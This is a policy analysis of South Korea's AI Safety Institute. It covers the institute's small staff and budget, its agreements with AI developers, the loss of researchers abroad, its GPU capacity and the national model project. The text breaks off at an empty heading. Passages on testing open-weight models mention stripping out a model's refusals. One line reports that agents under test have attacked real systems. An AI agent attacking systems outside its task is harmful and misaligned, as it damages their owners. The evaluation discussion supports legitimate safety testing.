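In September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science and ICT committee, released figures he had obtained from the ministry and the institute. The evaluation office had seven people, six technical evaluators who tested models and one person who dealt with law and standards. The whole institute's budget for the year was 8.9 billion won. In *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, 김 (2026) compares these numbers with those of three other countries.

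| Country | Staff | Budget in won |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 7 in the evaluation office, 6 of them technical | 8.9 billion |
| Britain | About 200 in total, more than 100 of them technical | About 121.6 billion |
| United States | 34, with a plan for 80 | About 23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31, with plans for 60 in 2026 and about 200 in the long run | More than 80 billion, after a supplementary budget |

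The rows are not fully comparable. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) compares Britain's 200 staff with Korea's six in its headline, but only the British figure includes policy and administrative staff. Britain still has at least 16 times as many technical staff, though some of them do research and may never run an evaluation.

The bodies also have different jobs. Britain's institute concentrates on dangerous capabilities and security. CAISI tests models for similar risks and also works on standards. Japan's institute, as its director explains in 村上 (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and acts as a hub for safety information. Japan's budget figure covers "related" spending, which may include more than the institute itself. Lee's numbers therefore don't reliably show how Korea ranks against Japan, but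 adjusting for remit would not bring Korea close to Britain.

At the exchange rate implied by the British figure, 8.9 billion won is about £4.8 million. That would pay for roughly 30 researchers at the top of the British institute's pay scale, with nothing left for the policy work, equipment and staff outside the evaluation office that Korea's institute must also fund. The institute has only five servers for running models. Even so, the 2026 budget was apparently a big improvement. Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, reports that Kim Myung-joo planned to use a sharp rise in funding that year to expand testing.

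The institute may get more money, but probably not enough to make much difference. The science ministry's draft budget for 2027 contains 27.4 billion won for all work on AI safety and trust, 36 percent more than in 2026. The institute would have to share this with programmes on deepfakes, ethics and impact assessment. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) cites figures from another Democratic Party lawmaker, Lee Ju-hee, showing that the total is 0.3 percent of the ministry's budget and that spending on AI performance and infrastructure is 224 times larger.

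That ratio is a little unfair, because well over half of the infrastructure money is for a single purchase of processors, and chips cost far more than testers. Without that purchase, the ratio falls to about 84 to one. The institute's small budget is the more serious problem, because a government could easily afford to double it.

### What the partnerships provide

In June 2026 the institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI. Digital Today reports that they will share knowledge about methods and benchmarks for testing high-risk uses, and exchange technical information on evaluation in Korean. They also plan joint evaluations using the institute's Korean-language test data. They left the tasks and schedule for later talks. The published descriptions of the agreement do not mention unreleased models.

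OpenAI already had memoranda with the American, British and Japanese institutes. Korea's agreement seems closer to the Japanese one, from May, than to those of the American and British institutes, which get models before release. Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026) describes the Japanese agreement as one to explore cooperation, exchange views and share good practice, which does not commit OpenAI to hand over anything in particular.

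The science ministry also signed memoranda with Google DeepMind in April and with Anthropic in June. The DeepMind memorandum covers safety frameworks and testing methods. The more ambitious Anthropic memorandum provides for adversarial tests of autonomous agents, tests for misuse in Korean, and quick sharing of information about cyber threats and weaknesses in finance and other important sectors. A company could use an unreleased model for tests like these, but the reported terms do not require it to.

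Kim Myung-joo's own account is the clearest evidence that these agreements had not brought early access. Five months after the OpenAI and Anthropic signings, he said the main task still ahead was getting access to models before launch. He said companies do not let the institute evaluate their models just because it wants to, so it has to become better at testing while the government pursues access through diplomacy and law.

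South Korea can offer developers expertise in testing models in Korean. The same model can give safer answers in English than in Korean, or the reverse, so a developer that tests only in English may miss faults that affect millions of users. The institute can find these faults more easily than a team in San Francisco. This expertise is probably why the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements both mention Korean. In return, the developers have so far agreed to exchange methods with the institute. To get models before launch, it would need to show them faults they had missed and would have wanted to know about earlier.

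The institute also works with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. In July 2025 they began discussing the Korean institute's AI Risk Map, which sorts risks by their causes, the stage at which they arise and the people or systems responsible. They agreed to look for further joint work when a Korean delegation visited Washington that November. IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025) says they plan to map AI risks to national security together. This could help the institute decide which dangers to test for, the first step in any evaluation. The work does not involve access to any models, released or unreleased, and IST has no frontier models to share.

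Kim also hopes that other countries will accept Korean results, so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each market. That would make the institute more attractive to developers. He has even said that South Korea would be willing to judge American and Chinese models if the two countries needed a third party, though he calls this a hope for now (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*).

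### The case for an independent institute

Lee Jeong-heon argues that the institute cannot hire enough specialists or evaluate models independently while it is a subsidiary of ETRI. He wants the National Assembly to amend Korea's AI Framework Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and control over its appointments.

The argument about hiring is strong. Britain attracted its researchers partly by exempting their posts from normal civil service pay, and a body that controls neither its budget nor its appointments cannot do that by itself. But the government could fix this without making the institute independent, since Britain's institute is part of the government and still hires and publishes.

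Lee's argument about credibility depends on what independence would mean in practice. Separating the institute from ETRI would help little if the science ministry still set its budget, because the ministry also promotes the national models the institute tests. A fixed budget and a right to publish without the ministry's approval would do more to reassure foreign governments that a good score for a Korean model was honest. Neither change would require OpenAI or Anthropic to give the institute a model before release.

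김's report on Lee's proposal includes no reply from the ministry and quotes no comment on the proposal from Kim Myung-joo, whose institute would gain the new powers. He did say in the report that Britain was ahead in evaluation and that South Korea was working to catch up. He added that evaluations are increasingly important for deciding whether to control a model, and that people often mention national safety institutes for this work because they are objective state bodies.

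Lawmakers were already trying to change the Act in other ways. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, seven of which had gone to the science and ICT committee. The bills it describes cover matters such as the permissions of AI agents, labels on AI-generated content and security reviews in public bodies. One, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. That might give the institute more to do, but none of these bills would make it independent. Lee called for an amendment in late September, after this count.

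A government decision may make his route easier. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should amend the Framework Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Amending the Act to give the institute its own budget would fit that rule. But the committee also wants a separate law for defence and security, which the Framework Act does not cover. If lawmakers treat tests for hacking and weapons as security work, the institute's most important evaluations could fall under that law, and amending the Framework Act alone would not settle who controls them.

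## South Korea's loss of AI researchers

The institute would be recruiting in a country that loses more AI specialists than it gains, even if the National Assembly let it do its own hiring, as Lee Jeong-heon proposes. Most published figures on this loss cover AI workers or scientists in general, few of whom could test a frontier model.

### The Bank of Korea's figures

The most detailed evidence comes from *Labor Market and Job Mobility of AI Professionals* (2025), by Park Geunyong, Seo Donghyun, Oh Samil and Han Jinsu of the Bank of Korea, the central bank. They used a database that Revelio Labs compiles from public LinkedIn profiles, with more than ten million job records for about 1.1 million people who had worked in South Korea at some point between 2010 and 2024. They counted anyone who listed at least one of a chosen set of AI skills as an AI worker.

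By one count, South Korea had about 57,000 AI workers in 2024, up from 27,000 in 2010 (Seo, *Low pay for AI talent is driving skilled workers overseas, BOK warns*). The country had a net outflow of AI workers in every year from 2010 to 2024 except 2020, and by 2024 about 11,000 Korean AI specialists were working abroad, 6,300 of them in the United States. Those 11,000 are about 16 percent of all Korean AI workers, so the 57,000 must exclude them. Among other workers, the share abroad was about six percentage points lower. The study also estimates that AI workers are 27 percentage points more likely to work abroad, but that can't be a simple difference in shares, because only 16 percent of them are abroad.

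These findings depend on who uses LinkedIn, which is less popular in South Korea than in the United States or Europe. Koreans who want a job abroad have the most reason to join it, so the study probably undercounts AI workers at home and overstates the share who leave. But it also misses anyone who went abroad for a doctorate straight after a Korean degree without ever working in Korea, and some of the best researchers take that route. The definition of an AI worker is also broad. The Korea Times' *Korea sees brain drain of AI talent amid low wage premium* lists big data and cloud computing among the relevant skills, so a cloud engineer who moves to Singapore counts as much as a researcher who joins Anthropic.

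The economists also estimated how much more AI workers earn than other workers in the same country. This wage premium was lowest in South Korea among the six countries they compared.

| Country | Wage premium for AI workers, 2024 | AI workers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 780,000 |
| Canada | 18% | Not given |
| Britain | 15% | 110,000 |
| France | 15% | 70,000 |
| Australia | 15% | Not given |
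| South Korea | 6% | 57,000 |

South Korea has about as many AI workers per capita as France, so it is hardly short of them by European standards. The larger pay premium in California probably understates the incentive to leave, because a Korean who moves there also gets a higher base salary.

The 6 percent figure, estimated from profiles, is also uncertain. According to The Asia Business Daily's *They Might All Be Lost Abroad*, small and medium-sized companies said they already pay a premium of 13.8 percent and were willing to raise it to 18.2 percent. But even 13.8 percent would leave South Korea in last place.

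### The OECD ranking, new doctorates and professors

The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry ranked South Korea 35th of the 38 OECD countries for AI talent flows in 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *The More Capable, the More They Leave* reports a net outflow of 0.36 per 10,000 people, compared with net inflows of 8.92 in Luxembourg and 1.07 in the United States. The same newspaper's *AI Talent Now Key to National Competitiveness* attributes the 0.36 figure to Stanford University's AI Index but reports it per 100,000 people.

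The first version, a net loss of 0.36 per 10,000 people, can't be right if "people" means residents. In a population of about 52 million, that would be a net loss of almost 1,900 specialists in one year. The Bank of Korea study found that 1.4 percent of the AI workers who changed jobs in 2024 moved abroad, so even if all 57,000 AI workers had changed jobs that year, only about 800 would have left. Stanford takes its data from LinkedIn, and earlier editions of the index gave the figure per 10,000 LinkedIn members. This edition probably does too, which would make the net loss a few hundred people a year at most.

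The survey of new doctorates covers science much more broadly. *Nearly 1 in 5 Korean science Ph.D.s plan to leave Korea* (Yoon, 2026) reports that the Korea Research Institute for Vocational Education and Training analysed the plans of 70,167 people who received doctorates between 2018 and 2025. In 2025, 17.7 percent of those in natural sciences and 11.5 percent of those in engineering were thinking of moving abroad, the highest shares in the period for both. The share for engineering is the better guide to AI, since 64 percent of the AI workers in the Bank of Korea study had engineering degrees. The engineering figure had been as low as 7.3 percent in 2021, when the pandemic made moving difficult.

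Many people who consider leaving never go. In another Bank of Korea survey, reported by The Asia Business Daily in November 2025, 42.9 percent of scientists and engineers working in South Korea were considering a move abroad within three years, but only 5.9 percent had concrete plans. Among those in their twenties and thirties, 70 percent were considering it. A new institute would most want to recruit these younger scientists and engineers, though few of them work on AI.

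The figure for professors is the least informative about AI because it covers all fields. Gi-Wook Shin, a Stanford sociologist, writes in *Without Securing Talent, Korea Has No Future*, an essay for Seoul National University's Institute for Future Strategy, that 56 of the university's professors moved abroad in four years. The university has more than 2,000 professors, so it lost less than one percent of them a year, although each professor who leaves also stops training Korean doctoral students.

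None of these figures separates AI safety researchers from other specialists or counts the Koreans at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so they are only a proxy for the loss of people who could test frontier models. The Bank of Korea study comes closest, but most of the people it counts probably build or use ordinary AI products.

### Why researchers leave

Low pay has more evidence behind it than any other cause. The Korea Times' *Korean researchers seek opportunities overseas despite record funding* (2026) reports that researchers with doctorates earned an average of 77.39 million won (about £42,000) a year at 23 state research institutes under the science ministry, including ETRI, the safety institute's parent. That is well below the lowest salary at Britain's institute. A new graduate without a doctorate earns about 55 million won at Samsung. In a survey of 1,244 employees of state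 institutes, 83.4 percent named low pay as a reason people leave. That figure is very high, even though respondents could choose several answers and employees of any organisation tend to complain about pay.

The government's recruitment results are better evidence. In 2026 the science ministry set up a unit to build public AI services and tried to recruit 26 specialists from the private sector. iNews24, a Korean news site, reported in November that 11 had passed the selection but four of them had withdrawn. The normal pay ceiling was below 100 million won for 23 of the 26 posts. AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned an average of about 107 million won in early 2025, and some at large companies make 200 million with bonuses. The specialists who turned the ministry down didn't need to emigrate to earn more. The safety institute may therefore lose more candidates to Samsung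 and Kakao than to OpenAI.

But pay can't fully explain why researchers leave. Canada has the second-highest premium in the Bank of Korea's comparison, yet it lost more AI workers than it gained in 2025, according to Stanford's 2026 index, as reported by ETV Bharat. Oh Samil, a Bank of Korea economist, calls relatively low pay one of the main reasons leading AI specialists go abroad, so there may be others. In November 2025, Ha Jung-woo, the South Korean president's senior secretary for AI, accepted that higher pay draws researchers abroad but thought that colleagues, the research environment and social recognition also mattered, as Werner (2025) reports in *South Korea Launches ‘National Scientists’ Program to Stem AI Talent Drain*.

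Career structure also contributes to the loss, though most of the evidence covers all the sciences, not only AI. In The Asia Business Daily's *Rather Than Endure a 1.5 Million KRW Stipend*, a robotics student says he chose an American doctorate after watching older colleagues live on 1.5 million won a month with no secure job to follow. His American university will pay him about three times as much. At one state institute in Daejeon, 70 people with doctorates apply for each new research post. An AI safety institute that offered secure jobs might recruit well.

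AI graduates also struggle to find work. Edaily's *정부가 키운 AI 석·박사 3명 중 1명 미취업…해외 이동도 늘어* (2026) reports that one in three graduates of state-funded AI master's and doctoral programmes had no job, and that more of them were going abroad. Academics replied in ZDNet Korea that the employment rate alone is a poor measure of graduate schools that also publish at leading conferences. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why so many graduates lack jobs when 69 percent of large companies plan to hire more AI staff. The companies say they can't find experienced people. The institute needs experienced people too, but it could try to train some of the graduates that companies pass over.

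The evidence on research freedom is weaker. Researchers have complained to The Korea Times about paperwork, shifting government priorities and limited control over their own work. The Chamber of Commerce also cites short-term evaluation and seniority-based pay, and finds that the best performers are the most likely to leave. If so, headcounts understate the loss. Neither source estimates how many researchers would stay if these conditions improved.

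The evidence that access to computing power affects whether researchers leave is mostly the government's belief that it does. When Ha discussed the brain drain, he pointed to a deal for 260,000 Nvidia processors, some of which would go to laboratories that don't have enough. It seems plausible that researchers who cannot run large experiments in Seoul would go where they can, but the surveys above include no figure for how often this happens.

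The appeal of frontier laboratories is the hardest cause to measure, and it may be one of the strongest for safety researchers. A Korean doctoral student at MIT told The Korea Times that starting salaries for new PhDs in Silicon Valley are about 300 million won, and up to 500 million in AI. Researchers who want to study the most capable models also have few other places to work. Korea's institute, unlike Britain's, cannot yet offer them access to unreleased models.

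### What two departures would do to a team of six

If each of the institute's six technical evaluators had a 10 percent chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, the institute would have an 11 percent chance of losing at least two that year. If each had a 20 percent chance, the figure would be 34 percent. The real risk is probably higher, because departures from a small team are rarely independent. Someone who joins a start-up or a laboratory often recruits a former colleague.

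Most obviously, each of the four remaining evaluators would have to do 50 percent more work to keep up the institute's recent pace of testing. They could instead test a third fewer models, which would do little harm if the work consisted mainly of running ready-made test sets. But the institute is moving towards simulated environments for agents, and these tests have to be run in full.

The loss of expertise could be worse. Suppose the six work in pairs, one on hacking, one on biological and chemical weapons and one on agents. If two people leave, and any two are equally likely to go, there is a one in five chance (3 of 15 possible combinations) that both come from the same pair and the institute loses a whole subject. Otherwise, two subjects are left with one person each, and no colleague who knows the subject can check that person's work.

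If hiring a replacement takes six months and the new evaluator is half as productive as an experienced one for the next six, the institute loses nine months of work with each departure. With two departures, it would lose 18 months, a quarter of what the team could have done in the year, not counting the time the remaining staff spend on training. The departing evaluators would also know the institute's secret test tasks, so if they joined a developer, the institute would have to rely on a confidentiality agreement or write new tasks. Britain's much larger institute would lose less than two percent of its technical staff if two people left.

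The team is small because the government has funded very few posts, not because researchers have emigrated. Six evaluators are about one for every 10,000 AI workers in the country, and South Korea could find another six even if the outflow continued. Emigration does make it harder to fill those posts with good people and keep them, so it matters most when the team has no one to spare.

### Do emigrants weaken a country or help it?

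The Chamber of Commerce treats emigration mainly as a loss. It estimates that each graduate who leaves costs the country about 215 million won in public education and 341 million won in future tax, assuming that the person never comes back and contributes nothing from abroad. Shin disagrees. He argues that a country can benefit from emigrants when they return with new skills (which he calls brain circulation) and when they stay abroad but work with people at home (brain linkage).

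South Korea's history gives some grounds for optimism about researchers who leave. Returning emigrants were vital to its economic development, and China studied the Korean and Taiwanese examples when designing its own policies. According to Shin, about 80 percent of Chinese students abroad have returned since the 2000s. The survey of new Korean doctorates is also somewhat encouraging, because in each year roughly 80 to 85 percent of those planning to leave wanted to do postdoctoral research, which is normally temporary. The Chamber's figures for researchers in all fields are nearly balanced, with 2.85 percent of Korean researchers moving to jobs abroad and an inflow of 2.64 percent.

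The number of AI workers in South Korea more than doubled between 2010 and 2024, despite a net outflow throughout the period. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks the country first in AI patents per head. This record makes it hard to argue that South Korea is running out of talent, although patents are a poor measure of the ability to test a model.

However, the doctoral survey recorded plans to leave and did not track who returned. The share who wanted a job abroad, rather than a research post, rose from 6.1 percent in 2018 to 12 percent in 2025. The Asia Business Daily reports that the number of Koreans with science and engineering doctorates working in the United States doubled from 9,000 in 2010 to 18,000 in 2021. Shin himself warns that overseas Koreans have become less inclined to return. He adds that China struggled to bring back its best scientists, who did not want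 to give up careers they had built elsewhere, so it worked with them abroad instead. The Koreans at frontier laboratories are probably more like those scientists than like the average postdoc.

Pillai, in *UAE Ranks Second Globally for AI Talent Migration*, reports that the United Arab Emirates had the second-highest net inflow of AI workers in 2025. AI Post, a Korean news site, describes LinkedIn data that place the Emirates and Luxembourg ahead of the United States, which ranks 11th. These rankings adjust for a country's size, which favours small rich states, so they are a poor guide to where the best researchers go. Attracting many AI workers also does not guarantee that a country can evaluate a frontier model. Neither Luxembourg nor the Emirates has a testing body comparable to Britain's.

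Japan may be a more useful example for South Korea. It lost AI workers on balance until 2019 and has gained them since 2020, when its index was 0.69. Japan introduced J-Skip, a visa for highly skilled professionals, in 2023, three years after the change that Korean commentators credit to policies like it. The change also came in the first year of the pandemic, the only year South Korea avoided a net outflow, but Japan has continued to gain workers even after South Korea's net outflow resumed. Britain, which also has a net inflow, offers visas to graduates of top universities and to people joining fast-growing companies.

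For testing models, circulation would help most if Koreans came home after a few years at a frontier laboratory or a foreign safety institute. They would bring practical skill in elicitation and might help win developers' trust, as recruits from DeepMind did for Britain's institute. But South Korea's current salaries and access to models give them little reason to return. Shin's essay gives no example of emigrants getting a public body early access to a model, so it remains a guess that Koreans at American laboratories will do this for South Korea.

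### Policies to keep researchers or bring them back

The government's most prominent response is the national scientists programme. Ha announced it in November 2025, and the science ministry adopted the final version on 31 August 2026. 송 (2026) describes the terms in *국가대표급 과학자 키운다…5년간 '국가과학기술자' 100명 선정*. The state will choose 20 leading scientists a year, aged 55 or under, and give each 100 million won to spend on research, conferences, students or salaries. They will also get a certificate, faster immigration checks and invitations to national events. Another 1,000 younger researchers will receive support over five years.

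It is too early for results, but the program's design doesn't fit the problem very well. The 20 annual places cover all of science and technology and will mostly go to people who already have good careers in South Korea. The grant is about a third of what the MIT student expects a new PhD to earn in a year in Silicon Valley. The places for younger researchers are more promising because they are the age group most likely to leave. Even so, the program may not add any evaluators to the safety institute.

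A special pay scale would be more direct and, for such a small team, cheap. If the six evaluators earn the average for researchers with doctorates at state institutes, raising each salary to 200 million won would cost about 740 million won a year, or 8 percent of the institute's budget. The ministry's attempt to hire 26 specialists shows what happens without such a scale. The difficulty is more likely to be political than financial, because other researchers at ETRI would reasonably ask why a colleague earns more than twice as much as they do. Britain dealt with this by paying a separate allowance for scarce technical skills.

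In November 2025 Ha also promised that professors and students would be able to hold industry posts at the same time. Joint appointments narrow the pay gap without changing the public salary scale, and they could let a university security expert work at the institute two days a week. But an evaluator who also works for Naver or Kakao should not test that company's models. The institute would do better to share staff with universities, or with companies that do not develop models.

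Secondments raise a similar question of independence. A year at Britain's institute would probably teach a Korean evaluator more than any course could, but it would also take away a sixth of the team, and the evaluator might receive a better offer while abroad. It would be safer to hire two or three more people before sending one. Secondments into the institute are easier to arrange, and the 24 organisations in its consortium are an obvious place to start.

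Unlike Britain, South Korea can use compulsory military service for men to keep AI researchers in the country. From 2027, researchers with master's degrees in AI will again be able to do three years of research at large companies instead of serving, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea reopens military service alternative for AI talent* (2026). Four companies asked for only 81 of the 120 places, partly because others did not meet the strict conditions. The plan also reserves another 120 places at state-funded and defence research institutes. If the safety institute could obtain even three of these through ETRI, it would gain junior staff who could not easily leave for three years. They would need training, and many might leave as soon as their service ended, but three years is a long time in a field where a set of hacking tasks can become too easy within a year.

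The government also wants to attract 2,000 foreign scientists by 2030. *비자·연구비·GPU까지 늘렸지만… AI 인재 지원은 아직 ‘따로따로’* (이, 2026) notes that support has expanded from visas to family settlement, research grants, teams and processors, but the schemes still operate separately. A foreign researcher may get a visa from one office and then have to apply to others for a grant and computing time. Foreign recruits might suit the institute well, especially those with experience at another safety institute, although they would probably still be excluded from tests related to national security.

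It will be hard to tell whether any of these policies work, because South Korea's outflow may shrink in the next figures whatever the government does. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) found that international moves by people with doctorates fell 19 percent worldwide this year, and that English-speaking destinations lost ground to continental Europe. The slowdown could also make this a good time to recruit Koreans in the United States, if some are less sure of their future there.

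Researchers who do not want to return could still help from abroad, and the magazine of South Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute has recommended remote work and professional networks for this purpose. Koreans at a frontier laboratory could do little of this work for a safety institute, because they owe their employer confidentiality and the institute might one day test their company's model. Academics and former laboratory staff have more freedom. They could review the institute's methods, help design tasks in Korean or train new evaluators for a few weeks each summer, and the institute could pay them by the day without changing its salary scale.

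## Computing power in South Korea: a national model and five servers for testing

More evaluators would not be enough, because Korea's institute also has few machines to run large models. It has five servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and 김 reports that it rents two of them from a private cloud company. Meanwhile, the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in a Korean frontier model project due to start in March 2027.

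### What the money would buy

Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that about 3.9 trillion won of the investment would pay for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for training data. The state would take shares in return, perhaps in a new company, so that the public benefits from any profits. Participating companies would have to match the investment with private money.

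The 4.7 trillion won investment is about 530 times the institute's budget for 2026. Because the GPUs should last for several years, a fairer comparison spreads the investment over five years, which still makes it about 100 times the institute's annual budget. The two sums would differ anyway, because training a large model takes far more computing than testing one.

The government could cheaply equip the institute much better, though. The science ministry's draft budget sets aside 3.85 trillion won for the 10,000 GPUs, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That is 385 million won each, presumably including the equipment around them, and at that price the institute's whole annual budget would buy 23. If its five servers hold the usual eight GPUs each, one percent of the planned purchase would be 100 GPUs, two and a half times as many as it has now.

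The institute could also rent servers. In August 2026 an official said that six months' use of the GPUs the ministry lends each team in its existing model competition is worth about 40 billion won, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. Each team appears to get about 1,000 B200s, an earlier Nvidia chip. At that rate, five more eight-GPU servers would cost about 3.2 billion won a year, over a third of the institute's budget but less than a thousandth of the planned investment.

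The institute might not have to wait for the frontier project. The state is spending about 2 trillion won in 2026 on another 10,000 advanced GPUs, including some Vera Rubins (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). A few dozen of these GPUs would help the institute a great deal and would hardly affect the companies that want the rest.

### What five servers can run

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training. Running the model at a useful speed normally requires holding all of them in GPU memory. A parameter stored at 8 bits takes one byte, so a model with one trillion parameters takes one trillion bytes, or one terabyte. At 16 bits, it takes two terabytes. The number of servers needed depends on their type, so the table covers three common types, each with eight Nvidia GPUs.

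| GPU type | Memory per server | Servers for one copy at 8 bits | Servers for one copy at 16 bits | Copies that fit on five servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.64 TB | 2 | 4 | 2 at 8 bits, or 1 at 16 |
| H200 | 1.13 TB | 1 | 2 | 5 at 8 bits, or 2 at 16 |
| B200 | 1.44 TB | 1 | 2 | 5 at 8 bits, or 2 at 16 |

These are minimums, because each test also needs memory for the text the model has read and written so far, and long agent tests involve a lot of text. An 8-bit copy on an H200 server leaves only about 0.13 terabytes for this, so few tests could run at once.

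GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is slightly smaller than the model in the table. It has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*), which is consistent with 16 bits per parameter. It uses only about 40 billion parameters for each token, which makes it faster but saves no memory, because the next token may need different ones. At 8 bits, GLM-5.2 would fit on one H200 server with a third of the memory to spare.

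Repeating a test mainly adds time. In Britain's simulated corporate network, each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. If a server processes 5,000 tokens a second, including both those the model reads and those it writes, ten attempts would take about 2.3 days. A hundred attempts, enough to measure a success rate to within about ten percentage points, would take 23 days on one server, or just under five days if each of the five servers ran its own copy of the model. The institute was evaluating about one model every 12 days up to April 2026. At that pace, running this test a hundred times on each model would occupy all five servers for almost two-fifths of the time.

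Lee Jeong-heon's office argues that the five servers cannot fully test models with trillions of parameters, or models without safeguards. These calculations mostly support the first claim. The institute could probably run one model of that size, but it could not test many such models thoroughly. The second claim is weaker, because removing a model's refusals does not make it larger. Standard retraining of every parameter would take about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 15 H200 servers for a trillion-parameter model. But testers can often remove refusals by changing a small part of the model, which takes little more memory than running it.

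Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, has also asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks. Korean companies would share it, and the institute would supply the hardware and testing tools, as 김 reports. Since agents under test have already attacked real systems, the facility may be as urgent as more GPUs.

### Testing open-weight models without permission

The institute needs these servers mainly for open-weight models, because closed models run on the developer's own hardware. Testers can examine an open-weight model in depth without the developer setting the schedule, limiting the number of attempts or asking to see the report first.

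CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example. Z.ai released the model's weights on 16 June, and the American testers' report is dated 8 July, about three weeks later. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran an 8-bit version on their own cloud servers, without sending any queries to Z.ai. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check that 8-bit storage had not noticeably weakened the model.

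They found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release, so open models trailed the best closed ones by about six months overall and four in hacking. Britain's institute estimated the hacking lag at four to seven months. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are still some months behind.

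Models a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. CAISI used a test called ExploitBench to measure how far models could get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57. On a well-known set of graduate science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Mythos 93, so an institute that relied on such questions would have seen almost no gap between them.

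Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But the model did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote. Korea's institute could download the same weights, but it would need staff with the time to write a test like that.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place, although the model's weights are open and anyone who downloads them can remove the refusals. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. Korea's institute could add useful results by testing versions with the refusals removed, since serious criminals would probably use those.

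이 reports that the institute already includes open-weight models in its evaluations. It doesn't need a developer's permission to test these models, so the main limits are its six evaluators and five servers. Kim does not think the institute can do every test itself. He wants specialist companies to take on particular fields, because testing whether a model helps to make dangerous chemicals requires different expertise from testing whether it makes teenagers dependent.

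A bad result from testing an open-weight model usually comes too late for the developer to fix the model, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Such tests also can't give the first warning of a danger that closed models posed months earlier. But Korean banks and hospitals can learn from them what an attacker with a few rented servers can now do to them.

### The national model project, from five teams to three

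Before it announced the frontier project, the government was running a competition to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many uses. It launched the competition in June 2025 with five teams and a target of reaching at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, and it later admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacant place. In August it eliminated Motif, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

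Dropping Motif was an odd choice for a competition meant to help South Korea catch up with the best models. Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The ministry called this the highest score for any model from outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). But benchmarks made up only 40 of the 100 points, and the ministry thought Motif's model was less useful in practice. The best and worst teams were only 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 in the experts' assessment and 5 in the users'.

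The competition has produced some respectable models. Stanford's AI Index raised its count of notable Korean models from 2025 from five to eight after the ministry asked for a recheck, and the eight include one from each of the five original teams, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. South Korea ranked third in the world, far behind the United States with 50 and China with 30. The Korean models were still well behind the best Chinese ones. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, the month the ministry cited Motif's score of 47.

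The government has begun to doubt its original plan. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in August that the competition's evaluation system was behind global standards. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that by late September the ministry was considering whether to hold the final round at all. Officials said the release of Mythos had changed the competition between countries. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, replied that American and Chinese models had already been advancing when the project began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

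*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry has kept the final round and now expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. The finalists will be able to join the frontier project or adapt their models to particular industries. Bae argues that many companies do not need a huge model and would do better with one that is cheaper, faster or more secure. That may well be right for a factory, but the competition began with a more ambitious purpose. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to abandon the national foundation model if the frontier project succeeds.

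The frontier project may face the same problem. Its stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, which are months behind the best closed ones and free to download. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the earlier competition was also meant to produce a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". He wants the government to say what the new model is for and how long it will take to build.

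The project could change whether South Korea counts as a middle power under Schwab and colleagues' definition, even if its institute still had six evaluators. 최 gives the speed of a Vera Rubin GPU as 35 quadrillion operations a second. If training achieved a tenth of that, 10,000 of them would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days, enough to cross the definition's threshold.

### Does an evaluator need a national model?

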